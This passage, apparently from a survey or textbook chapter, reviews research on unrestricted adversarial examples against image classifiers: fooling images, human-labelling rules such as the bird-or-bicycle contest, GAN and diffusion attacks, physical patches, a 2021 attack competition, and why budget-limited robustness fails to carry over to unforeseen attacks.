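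Fooling images are a different case because they have no human label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced pictures that mean nothing to people but that networks label with near certainty. For each class, their program kept the image that had received the highest confidence so far. In each round it picked one of these images, altered it at random and ran the network on the result. If the new image received higher confidence for any class than that class's current image, it replaced the current image.

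The researchers tried two ways of representing an image. In the first, the program altered individual pixels, which produced static. In the second, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes. On MNIST, both methods soon produced unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. The pixel method did less well on ImageNet, where the network's median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, though it passed 99% for 45 classes. The pattern method reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as the network's median for natural photographs.

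Nguyen and colleagues added an extra class for fooling images to their MNIST network and retrained it, but the program found new images that fooled the retrained network, even after they repeated this many times.

People who know the intended class can sometimes see why the network chose it, as with the red stitching on a white background in the "baseball" image. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), reported that people could work out the labels that machines had given to fooling images and to perturbed digits. Dujmović and colleagues disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They found that agreement between people and networks was weak, varied a great deal between participants and images, and fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. Guessing a machine's label from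 a short list is also different from recognising an object. A person who picks "baseball" because of the stitching probably wouldn't say that the picture shows a baseball.

H(x) therefore does not exist for a fooling image, and the classifier should abstain. Under the definition of U(f), however, calling static a bird is not a confident mistake. This gap matters when a classifier is used where attackers can submit anything, as with the stolen phone.

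### The bird-or-bicycle labelling rule

For their contest, Brown and colleagues needed a rule that would settle the label of any picture an attacker might submit. They chose a task with only two classes, birds and bicycles. At least three judges examine each image, and each judge goes through these steps:

1. The judge says whether the photograph contains a bird or a depiction of a bird, such as a toy, a painting or a cartoon. The possible answers are "definitely yes", an unsure yes, an unsure no and "definitely no". A judge who answers "definitely" also declares confidence that no other judge would guess the opposite.
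2. The judge answers the same question about a bicycle or a depiction of a bicycle.
3. If one class is definitely absent and the other may be present, the judge marks the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle.
4. The judge says whether this object is complete within the frame, whether it is free of anything that hides part of it, and whether it is a real bird or bicycle. A painting, drawing, sculpture or toy fails, but a photorealistic rendering is acceptable.

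The image is unambiguous only if all judges answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other, so a single unsure judge is enough to reject it. The largest object must also take up at least half of the image, and it must not be cut off, partly hidden or a depiction.

A picture of a toy bird fails at the last step because the bird is not real, even if all judges agree that the picture depicts a bird and no bicycle. The classifier may therefore call it a bicycle without penalty. A toy bird on the handlebars would also disqualify a photograph of a real bicycle, because the judges could no longer answer "definitely no" when asked whether it contains a bird.

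A bicycle seen end-on is real and complete, and all the judges may recognise it, but it is so narrow from this angle that it covers far less than half of an ordinary photograph. The image therefore fails the size condition. This condition is hard to apply to bicycles from any angle, because the instructions do not specify whether the gaps between the spokes and inside the frame count as part of the object. If the gaps do not count, few bicycles could cover half of an image, even from the side.

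Suppose someone builds a working bicycle with a frame shaped like a bird. An image of it would fail because of the bird class. The judges would agree that it shows a bicycle, but many would say the frame depicts a bird, and the others could hardly be confident that nobody would say so.

A photorealistic rendering of a sparrow is allowed if it meets the other conditions, so attackers can use graphics software or an image generator instead of finding or photographing a real bird. Allowing renderings is also practical, because judges who see only the picture cannot reliably tell a good rendering from a photograph.

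The rule makes the labels reliable by excluding most pictures, including some that people label easily, such as a small bird high in the sky or a bicycle behind a lamp post. A classifier that makes no confident mistakes on the allowed images could still mislabel a half-hidden bicycle in the street. A failure under this rule is serious because the attacker could use only large, complete and obvious objects.

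A panel of three judges will often pass an image that some people find ambiguous. If nine people in ten would be certain that an image shows a bird, it has a 73% chance of passing a panel of three, compared with 12% for a panel of twenty. An attacker could keep submitting borderline images until one passes. As a safeguard, Brown and colleagues let defenders appeal to a review board, which can ask more judges.

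### How far people can serve as the standard

If the human label is correct by definition, people can never be wrong. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reject this definition because it would make adversarial examples for people impossible. They use the label of the unaltered original as the truth and assume that a small change to the image leaves that label correct. This does not work for an unrestricted input that has no original. A lifelike mechanical bird that deceives every judge counts as a bird in U(f), so a classifier that correctly labels it "machine" counts as wrong.

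This would matter little if people were rarely misled, and several teams have tested that with computed images. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 participants pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by flickering patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". For each picture, they had computed a perturbation that made ten networks choose the wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 32 of the 255 brightness steps. For comparison, they added the same perturbation upside down to other copies of the pictures.

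People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, but only marginal for spiders and snakes. In other trials neither label was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the label the perturbation favoured more often than chance, so the perturbations probably did more than spoil the pictures. Elsayed and colleagues say that viewers without a time limit were generally not fooled, but they support this mainly by inviting readers to look at the pictures.

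Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence on unhurried viewers in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Their first experiment has the same design as Elsayed and colleagues' and the same number of participants for every pair of labels, so it is probably not independent. They then repeated the test on cats and dogs without a time limit. Viewers made errors 13.5% of the time with the perturbation and 8.9% of the time with its flipped version. The researchers concede that the perturbation may have hidden useful details in some pictures.

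In three further experiments, with almost 400 participants each, people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In one of these experiments, the researchers had perturbed one version towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants chose the version that looked more like a cat. With changes of at most two brightness steps, they made the choice that the perturbation favoured in 52% of trials, a small but statistically reliable difference from the 50% expected by chance. A neural network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations made that choice in 85.3% of trials. When participants had to label a single altered image, they made few errors even with changes of 16 steps, so the perturbations rarely change what people say a picture shows.

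*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports much larger effects. The researchers used adversarially trained networks to compute changes to photographs, then showed 119 people the altered images for 200 milliseconds each. Participants chose among nine labels, including "dog", "bird" and "crab". At an ℓ₂ budget of 30, about 90% of the answers did not match the original photograph. When the researchers aimed at a particular label, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

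Gaziv and colleagues' budget of 30 is about five times the longest change that the usual ImageNet budget allows. Spread evenly over the image, it changes every value by about 20 brightness steps. They call it small because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart and random changes of this length do not disrupt people's perception, but it is enough to draw an animal. When they started from random noise instead of a photograph, people named the intended animal 70% of the time, although the pictures were unconvincing for some classes. The participants were therefore probably right in many cases about what the altered picture showed. Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers encountered the same effect on CIFAR-10.

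Judges in the bird-or-bicycle task work under easier conditions than the participants in the three studies. Their instructions mention no time limit, and they can say that they are unsure. In the main experiments of all three studies, people had to pick one of the options, so the results do not show how often a whole panel would be misled and also certain. If all of Gaziv and colleagues' targeted images were equally convincing, three independent viewers would all choose the intended label only about 22% of the time, and some of them would be guessing. If all the judges were certain that a picture showed the animal the attacker intended, that animal would be its label, whatever the original photograph showed.

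## How unrestricted adversarial images are made

An attacker who may submit any image still has to find one that the classifier gets wrong. Almost all possible images look like random noise, so searching at random is hopeless. Practical attacks search a much smaller set of images, most of which have an obvious label, such as rotated copies of one photograph or the outputs of an image generator.

### Rotations, warps and colour changes

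In the simplest search space, the attacker chooses only three numbers: the angle to rotate a photograph and the distances to shift it horizontally and vertically. Engstrom and colleagues, in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), showed that small rotations and shifts alone can greatly reduce accuracy. The correct label stays obvious, since a dog tilted by a few degrees is still clearly a dog. But tilting a picture moves every edge in it, which changes the pixel values so much that the result usually lies far outside a normal perturbation budget.

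A survey, *Adversarial Examples - A Complete Characterisation of the Phenomenon* (2018), describes three ways researchers searched for the worst rotation and shift. They followed the gradient, tried every point on a grid, or picked several transformations at random and kept the most damaging one. The grid search is practical because there are few combinations to test. For example, 31 angles and five shifts along each axis give 775 copies, and the attacker needs only the classifier's outputs. Accuracy fell by between 34% and 90%, depending on the model and dataset, even though the training images had included random rotations and shifts. Such training lowers the average error over all angles, but it can still leave individual angles that an attacker can exploit.

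Naderi, Goli and Kasaei (2021), in *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres*, extended the idea to perspective warps, which make a picture look as though the camera had moved. Their program slides three points on the edge of the image towards its centre and computes the warp from their new positions. A second network, which learns to tell warped pictures from originals, penalises implausible results. The attack's average success rate, based on human evaluation, was 93.5% on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They also report an average accuracy loss of 73% over six datasets, including ImageNet, but the 93.5% figure covers only the two sets of digits. They call the attack black-box, although it uses gradients of the target's loss, which an outsider would have to estimate.

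Colour attacks change a picture's colours but keep its shapes. An early attack by Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shifts hue and saturation but not brightness. People can usually still name the object, except where colour determines the class, as with many bird species. The changes are often easy to see, as raters in a study by Fazlija and colleagues confirmed for three colour attacks.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

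An attacker who has a three-dimensional model of an object can search over its position and orientation, a search over at most six numbers. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues used a graphics program to render familiar objects and looked for poses that a classifier mislabels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as a white-box attack with no limit on how far the pose may change.

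The textbook treats the attack as a borderline case between adversarial robustness and generalisation to unfamiliar data. Photographs of buses nearly always show them upright, so a classifier may fail on an overturned bus even if nobody chose the angle to fool it. An attacker with access to the classifier can pick out the poses on which it performs worst.

The attacker knows which object the program has rendered, but people may not recognize it. A bus seen from directly below may puzzle a person as much as it does a network. Measuring the success rate of this kind of attack therefore requires asking people what they see. The bird-or-bicycle rule would exclude many odd poses anyway, because the object must fill half of the image.

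### Images made from scratch by generative networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and the discriminator learns to tell these pictures from real ones. As they train against each other, the generator's pictures become more realistic. Some generators also take a label, so a user can ask for a picture of the digit 7, for example.

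Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, searched the latent codes of such a generator g. They started from a random code z⁰ with m entries and adjusted the code z to minimise

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ = −log f(t | g(z, y))

L₁ = (1/m) · Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

L₂ = −log c(y | g(z, y))

Here y is the label requested from the generator, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. L₀ falls as the target classifier f becomes more confident in t. L₁ keeps the code close to its starting point, so different starts lead to different pictures. L₂ falls when a second classifier c, trained along with the generator, still classifies the picture as y.

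The search works for much the same reason as an attack on pixels. If the target's score is roughly linear in the latent code, small changes to all m entries add up.

Since c is itself a network that can make mistakes, Song and colleagues had people check the results. Five online workers each labelled every picture or said it belonged to no class, and the majority decided. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority's answer matched the recorded label 99.6% of the time.

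| Target classifier | Images | Success of small perturbations | Success of the GAN attack, by human vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified (Raghunathan and colleagues) | MNIST | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Certified (Kolter and Wong) | MNIST | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | Faces, male or female | 20.5% | 91.1% |

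In the tests on certified classifiers, the researchers kept only pictures that the classifier had mislabelled. The last column gives the share of these that people labelled as the generator intended, so it is not the classifier's error rate. People often disagreed about the digit 1, where the share was only 48.3% for one certified classifier and 57.3% for the other. Song and colleagues note that the certificates remain true, because they only cover images close to a given original.

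A larger perturbation can also defeat a certified classifier, but people spot it more easily. The team raised the PGD budget to 0.31 against Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier and got a similar success rate of 86.0%. When people saw an attacked digit next to a real one, they picked out the PGD image 92.9% of the time and the GAN image 76.8% of the time.

The pictures did not transfer well to other networks. Mądry and colleagues' network mislabelled all the pictures that people had approved in this test, but a network of the same design without adversarial training labelled 95.1% of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 78.3% when the attacker also added noise of up to 0.3 to the pictures.

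Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, retrained the generator so that most of its pictures fool a particular classifier, instead of searching for one code at a time. The gradients for realism and deception tend to point in opposite directions, so the researchers started from a generator that already made realistic pictures, reduced the reward for deception once a picture fooled the classifier, and applied that reward in only some of the training steps.

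People gave the intended label to 80% of the pictures that fooled Kolter and Wong's certified MNIST classifier, compared with 90% of those that fooled an ordinary classifier. Without the retraining step, people gave the intended label to only 66% of the misclassified pictures. To measure realism, the researchers asked people to find the one generated digit among ten. People missed about half of the digits made against the certified classifier, whereas they would have missed 90% of perfectly realistic ones.

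Dunn and colleagues also let the defender respond. In each round, they retrained a generator to attack an MNIST classifier, added 80,000 of the generated images to the classifier's training data, and trained the classifier until it labelled almost all of them correctly. After 30 rounds, a newly retrained generator could still fool the classifier more than 80% of the time.

For ImageNet, the team adapted BigGAN, then a leading image generator, to attack the ordinary network ResNet-152. Within 40 training steps, the classifier mislabelled more than 99% of the generator's pictures. Producing a chosen wrong label was harder, typically taking about 100 steps to succeed for 10% of the pictures. The researchers report only one check on these pictures, the Inception Score, an automatic measure of the quality and variety of generated images. It typically fell from 70 to 12. With a drop this large,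 it is unclear how many of the pictures still had a plain label, so the 99% figure is not a rate of confident mistakes.

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence on detailed pictures in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. They used StyleGAN, a generator with separate controls for style and for random fine detail. In pictures of bedrooms, some style controls set the viewpoint, others the furniture, and others the colours and materials. The attack usually needed fewer than ten small steps to fool an ordinary Inception-v3 network. Three people labelled each of 4,800 attacked pictures of scenes, cars and cats. The majority label matched the intended one for 98.7% of the pictures with altered style and 99.7% of those with altered fine detail.

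They then showed 800 of the car and cat pictures to a classifier protected by randomized smoothing. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% after changes to fine detail and 21.7% after style changes. The researchers say their attack "can break certified defenses", but the changed pictures are farther from the originals in pixel distance than the certificate covers.

The human check did not cover the study's face pictures, which the classifier had to label as male or female. In some of them, the attack removed a man's beard or made a woman's features more masculine. These changes may have affected how people would label the pictures as well as how the classifier did, so the success rate on faces is less convincing than the one on scenes.

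### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in recent attacks. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) list 18 papers that use them against image classifiers and ten that attack models combining images with text. A typical attack on a classifier works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses a real photograph into a latent code.
2. The program runs the diffusion process backwards for a number of steps. This gives a noisier code from which the model can rebuild the photograph.
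3. It adds a change δ to the noisy code.
4. The diffusion model removes the noise step by step, and a decoder turns the result into a picture.
5. The program measures how δ affects a classifier's loss, adjusts δ to raise the loss, and repeats from step 3.

The diffusion model turns the altered latent code into an image that looks like a photograph, which keeps the true class obvious to a viewer. Many attacks also prompt the model with the name of the true class, or penalise visible differences from the original image.

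Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *IDATA* how the main versions differ. The content-based attack ACA alters the latent code directly. DiffAttack disrupts the part of the model that links image regions to words in the prompt, while keeping the layout the same. VENOM uses text to guide the changes.

The IDATA attack is designed to use less memory. Computing the effect of δ normally means storing every denoising step, but IDATA uses steps it can run exactly in reverse, so it can recompute them when needed. This reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes. IDATA also restricts δ to coarse features of the latent code, because fine changes tend to produce visible artefacts and may depend on quirks of one network.

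Pan and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from a standard ImageNet test set to attack four surrogate networks. They then tested the pictures made with each surrogate on ten other networks. The table shows the average share of pictures that those ten networks mislabelled.

| Attack | Type of change | Made against ResNet-50 | Made against Inception-v3 | Made against Swin-B | Made against Mixer-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
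| DI-FGSM | Pixels | 40.5% | 26.4% | 45.8% | 30.9% |
| cAdv | Colour | 40.9% | 20.8% | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| VENOM | Diffusion | 55.6% | 36.1% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 60.9% | 34.6% | 61.2% | 53.1% |
| ACA | Diffusion | 60.5% | 36.7% | 64.2% | 55.2% |
| IDATA | Diffusion | 62.7% | 37.6% | 65.0% | 56.6% |

The Inception-v3 column differs from the paper's because the paper's averages in that column mistakenly include Inception-v3 itself. All the figures also include ordinary errors, since the networks mislabelled an average of 10.6% of the unaltered photographs.

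IDATA leads ACA by only one or two points, a small margin for a test on 1,000 photographs. They differ more clearly in LPIPS, an automatic estimate of how different two pictures look. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, IDATA's pictures scored 0.133 and ACA's 0.378, where lower means closer to the original. Pan and colleagues report no human labels, so nobody knows how many of the successful pictures are unambiguous.

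The team also tested pictures made to fool Mixer-B on four adversarially trained networks, which mislabelled 62.8% of IDATA's pictures and 29.5% of DI-FGSM's. These networks were trained with methods from about 2018, so the result is weak evidence about the best current robust models.

Attacks without a surrogate need more queries. According to *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), one earlier unrestricted attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries, and a later one that searches a GAN's latent codes needs fewer than 20,000. The later attack requires a generator made for the photograph's subject, such as faces, and cannot reproduce the starting photograph exactly.

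Medical images raise a further problem with labels, because only a trained reader can tell whether an altered image still shows the same signs of disease. A layperson can confirm only that it is a chest X-ray. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports that a diffusion attack reduced the performance of three networks more than FGSM and PGD did, while the lungs and heart kept their normal appearance. In one example, an X-ray labelled as showing fluid around the lung was classified as "emphysema" after the attack.

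### Searching for natural photographs

An attacker can run a classifier on a large collection of photographs and keep the ones it gets wrong, without altering or generating any images. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks et al., 2019) describes ImageNet-A, a well-known collection of such photographs.

How long this search takes depends on the classifier's ordinary error rate. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the 11 networks mislabelled between 3.0% and 23.5% of the unaltered photographs, so an attacker would have found a failure within a few dozen pictures. Many errors on ImageNet involve classes that people also confuse, such as similar breeds of dog, and would not count as confident mistakes. Telling birds from bicycles is much easier. If a classifier failed on one unaltered photograph in 100,000, the attacker would have to check about 100,000 photographs, which a program can do quickly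 if it can query the classifier that many times.

One advantage of natural photographs as evidence is that nobody can blame a classifier's errors on unnatural edits. But a public collection is a fixed test. Its pictures were chosen because earlier networks misclassified them, and developers can train new classifiers to handle them. A new attacker would instead search for pictures that fool the new classifier.

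### Patches and physical objects

Some attacks work on objects in front of a camera. In 2017, Tom Brown and others designed a printed patch that changes the label a classifier gives to almost any scene containing it. Other researchers have used patterned spectacle frames to mislead face recognition, and stickers to mislead a road-sign classifier. The attacker searches for a patch or sticker design, which has to work from different distances and angles.

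*VIPA* (2026) projects a pattern of light onto an object and tests the result from 20 viewpoints. In one setting, patterns designed for a single classifier caused a wrong label about 70% of the time, but produced the attacker's chosen label at most 20% of the time.

People can usually still name an object that has a sticker or a pattern of light on it. But the bird-or-bicycle rule disqualifies a picture if a patch covers part of the bird, so the attacker would have to put the patch in the background.

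### The 2021 Tianchi competition

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest on the online platform Tianchi that tested many attacks in the same way. It drew 3,007 submissions from around 100 teams. The organisers chose 15,000 ImageNet photographs that the target networks labelled correctly and used 5,000 in each of three stages. Contestants had no access to the target networks, so they had to alter the photographs using attacks that would transfer from other models.

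A program scored the first two stages by the formula

score = 100 × S₁ × S₂ × S₃

S₁ is the share of pictures that fooled the target. S₂ measures how natural the whole set looked. S₃ uses LPIPS to measure how close the altered pictures were to their originals, and it falls to zero when the difference reaches 0.7. The organisers included S₃ to stop contestants from submitting other people's published adversarial images, but it also ruled out pictures made from scratch.

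In the final stage, the organisers ran each finalist's program on 5,000 unseen photographs. Five people compared each picture that fooled the target with its original. If most thought the content had changed, the picture scored nothing. Otherwise it earned up to one point, depending on their average rating of its quality.

| Team | Machine score, stage 1 | Machine score, stage 2 | Final human score | Main type of change |
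|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 81.98 | 74.93 | 2,210 | Pixel changes of 4 to 64 brightness steps |
| GoodAdv | 42.40 | 57.32 | 2,114 | Mostly changes to fine detail |
| DemiguiseWoo | 84.69 | 63.31 | 1,861 | Pixel changes, with a penalty for visible differences |
| Advers | 87.80 | 66.27 | 1,816 | Pixel changes of up to 32 brightness steps |
| fangzheng00 | 71.17 | 56.37 | 1,805 | Pixel changes of up to 16 brightness steps |

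The winning team made each photograph adversarial against a group of eight networks and tested it on eight others. They began with a small limit on pixel changes and raised it only until the image fooled the second group. Although the contest was for unrestricted attacks, its scoring encouraged small pixel changes, since both the scoring program and the human judges gave higher scores to pictures that stayed close to the original. Advers tried many methods in the first stage and chose pixel changes because they earned a higher machine score.

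The machine scores predicted the human result poorly. Advers had the highest first-stage score of these five teams and fooled the target on 95.48% of the final photographs, but it came fourth. GoodAdv had by far the lowest first-stage score and came second because its pictures looked better to people. The targets were large, accurate networks with only simple protection, such as blurring each picture before labelling it, so the contest does not show how the entries would do against adversarially trained models.

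### Human labels and defended targets

The competition is a reason to be cautious about Dunn and colleagues' ImageNet attack and about IDATA, since both rely on automatic scores of image quality. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that used human labels and attacked classifiers built to resist attack. Song and colleagues did this for digits and faces, and Dunn and colleagues did it for MNIST digits. Poursaeed and colleagues combined a thorough human check with an attack on a certified classifier for everyday photographs, but only of cars and cats.

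None of these checks meets the standard for an unambiguous image, which requires every judge to agree and to be certain. An image can get a majority of three or five judges even if some disagree or are unsure. But a defender who claims that a classifier makes no confident mistakes has to be right about every picture. Song and colleagues made 10,000 digits that one certified classifier mislabelled, and majorities of the workers gave about 8,700 of them the intended label. At least one of those would very likely pass a stricter panel. However, the classifier had to choose a digit for every picture and could not abstain.

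## Why robustness within a budget does not carry over

A certificate can be true while the classifier still mislabels thousands of readable digits, as Song and colleagues showed with two certified MNIST classifiers. Their result is one case of a general argument, which has five premises:

1. A perturbation budget covers almost none of the pictures that an attacker may submit.
2. Outside the budget, a training program does not know the correct labels of the pictures it makes.
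3. Resistance to one kind of change need not extend to another.
4. A classifier can be too stable and keep its answer when the content of a picture has changed.
5. Networks confidently assign each class a vast range of images that people would not.

The evidence for some of these is much better than for others.

### Most pictures lie outside the budget

The tiny share of all images that a perturbation budget covers, as Brown and colleagues estimated it, comes from a short calculation. An image of 229 by 229 pixels has 52,441 pixels with 256 possible values each. A budget of 16 brightness steps in either direction leaves about 32 of those values open. With 40,152 ImageNet test photographs, the budget covers at most this share of all images:

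40,152 × (32/256)⁵²⁴⁴¹

The base-10 logarithm of this number is 4.6 − 52,441 × 0.90309, or about −47,354, so the share is about 10⁻⁴⁷³⁵⁴. However, a colour image has three values per pixel, and 16 steps in either direction allow 33 values instead of 32. With both corrections, the share is about 10⁻¹³⁹⁹⁷⁰.

However, the budget's tiny share of image space doesn't show that it leaves out anything important, because nearly all the images outside it are static. The set of all recognisable pictures would also fill a vanishingly small share of that space.

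Distances between photographs are better evidence. Gaziv and colleagues report that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in the ℓ₂ norm. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 16 steps moves it only about 24 in the same norm, so a second photograph of the same bird will usually lie far outside the norm ball around the first.

Training within a budget does make a network more stable around new photographs that resemble its training photographs. Researchers test this by measuring robust accuracy on images the network never saw in training. But an unrestricted attacker can also submit a warped photograph, a bird in strange colours or a rendering from an odd angle, and robust accuracy on ordinary photographs does not measure how the network handles these.

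### Outside the ball, nobody supplies the label

Adversarial training gives the altered picture x + δ the same label y as the original photograph x. Without a limit on δ, that label can be wrong. If x shows a bird, the picture with the largest loss might be a perfect photograph of a bicycle, because the classifier gives "bird" almost no probability. The classifier would be right, and training it on this picture with the label "bird" would make it worse.

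The trainer would really like to solve a different problem:

max over {x′ : H(x′) = y} of L(θ, x′, y)

Here the attacker may choose any picture that people label y. But H has no formula, so only a panel of people can evaluate it, and the program cannot compute a gradient through their judgement. A panel can judge the modest number of images in a contest such as Brown and colleagues', but not the number that training needs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and training requires many passes through them. With three judges per image, each pass would take 150,000 judgements, even if the judges saw only the finished attack images.

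A designer can replace the panel with an automatic substitute, such as an image generator that makes pictures of a requested class. The substitute is sometimes wrong, as the human checks in Song and colleagues' tests showed, and a search for high loss tends to find its mistakes. If the generator produces a 7 when the requested class is 1, a classifier that correctly labels the picture "7" appears to have failed, and the resulting high loss makes the search more likely to select that picture.

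Even good substitute labels cover only the pictures that one generator makes. In tests by Dunn and colleagues, a retrained generator could still fool a classifier that had trained on the output of earlier generators.

Some changes to an image, such as a small rotation or a light snowfall, do not require anyone to recheck its label. Designers can therefore train a network against several such changes, each with its own limit, and hope that the resistance extends to other kinds of change.

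### Resistance to several kinds of change

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that no classifier can resist several kinds of change at once in a simple artificial task. One of their attackers works within an ℓ∞ budget, and another within an ℓ₁ budget, which limits the sum of the sizes of the changes.

In this task the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ of at least one half. It also has d weak features, each equal to y·η plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Here η is small and d is large, for example η = 0.02 and d = 10,000. The sum of the weak features is then 200·y on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time.

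The two attackers have opposite strengths:

- The ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by 2η, which is 0.04 here. This moves the sum of the weak features by 400, enough to make them look like the other class, but cannot flip x₀.
- The ℓ₁ attacker may make changes that add up to 2. This is enough to flip x₀ from +1 to −1, but moves the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

A classifier that relies on the strong feature, x₀, resists the ℓ∞ attacker but fails against the ℓ₁ attacker, and the reverse is true of one that relies on the weak features. If the ℓ∞ attacker alters an example of class +1, x₀ still indicates +1 but the weak features look like −1. If the ℓ₁ attacker flips x₀ in an example of class −1, the result has exactly the same statistical distribution. No classifier can tell these two cases apart, although their correct labels differ. Any classifier's error rates against the two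 attackers must therefore average at least 50%, which is no better than giving every example the same label.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. They also considered an attacker who mixes two kinds of change, for example using half the pixel budget and half the permitted rotation. For linear classifiers, mixing changes from two norms gives the attacker no advantage over picking the better of the two, but mixing pixel changes with rotations can give one. Neural networks behaved the same way in their experiments. A classifier can therefore resist each kind of change separately and still fail when an attacker combines them.

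The conflict was much milder on real images than in the artificial task. The researchers trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the most damaging of several attacks on each image. Error rates were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than for networks trained against one attack alone. The result was worse for MNIST with all three norms (ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞). That network seemed robust only because its gradients were misleading, which made gradient-based attacks fail. Its accuracy was 52% under attacks that did not use gradients. Earlier researchers had built separate MNIST networks that resisted each kind of change, but no single network that resisted them all.

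Tramèr and Boneh warn that their proofs may not apply in practice, because their artificial data are much simpler than real images. Their experiments also gave the defender an advantage it would not have against real attackers, because the networks were trained and tested on the same kinds of attack.

### Attacks that the defender did not expect

The ImageNet-UA benchmark removes this advantage by testing networks on attacks absent from their training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced it, using 100 ImageNet classes and six attacks: ℓ₁ changes, elastic warps, artificial fog, artificial snow, striped textures called Gabor noise, and changes to the compressed JPEG version of an image. Each attack optimises its details, such as the brightness of each snowflake, to raise the classifier's loss.

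The researchers averaged accuracy over six strengths of each attack and divided it by the best accuracy that adversarial training against that same attack had achieved. A score of 100 therefore means that a network does as well as one prepared for the attack. The table shows what happened as they enlarged the ℓ∞ budget used in training:

| Training budget, in brightness steps | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
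|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some robustness does carry over to unforeseen attacks. Training with a budget of four steps tripled the average score on them. Training against ℓ₂ changes raised it further, to 50.7, about half of what preparing directly for each attack would achieve, although clean accuracy fell to 76.8%. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ changes together took twice as much computation and reached only 50.9.

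Larger ℓ∞ budgets eventually made the networks worse at resisting other attacks. When the budget rose from 4 to 16 steps, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points, while the score against unforeseen attacks fell by almost five. Kang and colleagues think that the networks fitted the ℓ∞ changes too closely. Choosing between these networks by ℓ∞ score alone would have meant picking the one that was worse against unforeseen attacks.

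In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the 2019 paper under the same title, extending the benchmark to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and changing the attacks and the score. The eight main attacks now include wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons, coarse pixelation and shifted colour bands. The new score is the average accuracy under these attacks, so it is not comparable with the older one. They also ran a human study to check that the medium-strength attacks keep the content of the pictures.

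| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Average under eight unforeseen attacks | Lowest under any one of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ₂, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base | Adversarial, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
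| ViT-base | Adversarial, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Not adversarial | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | Not adversarial | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

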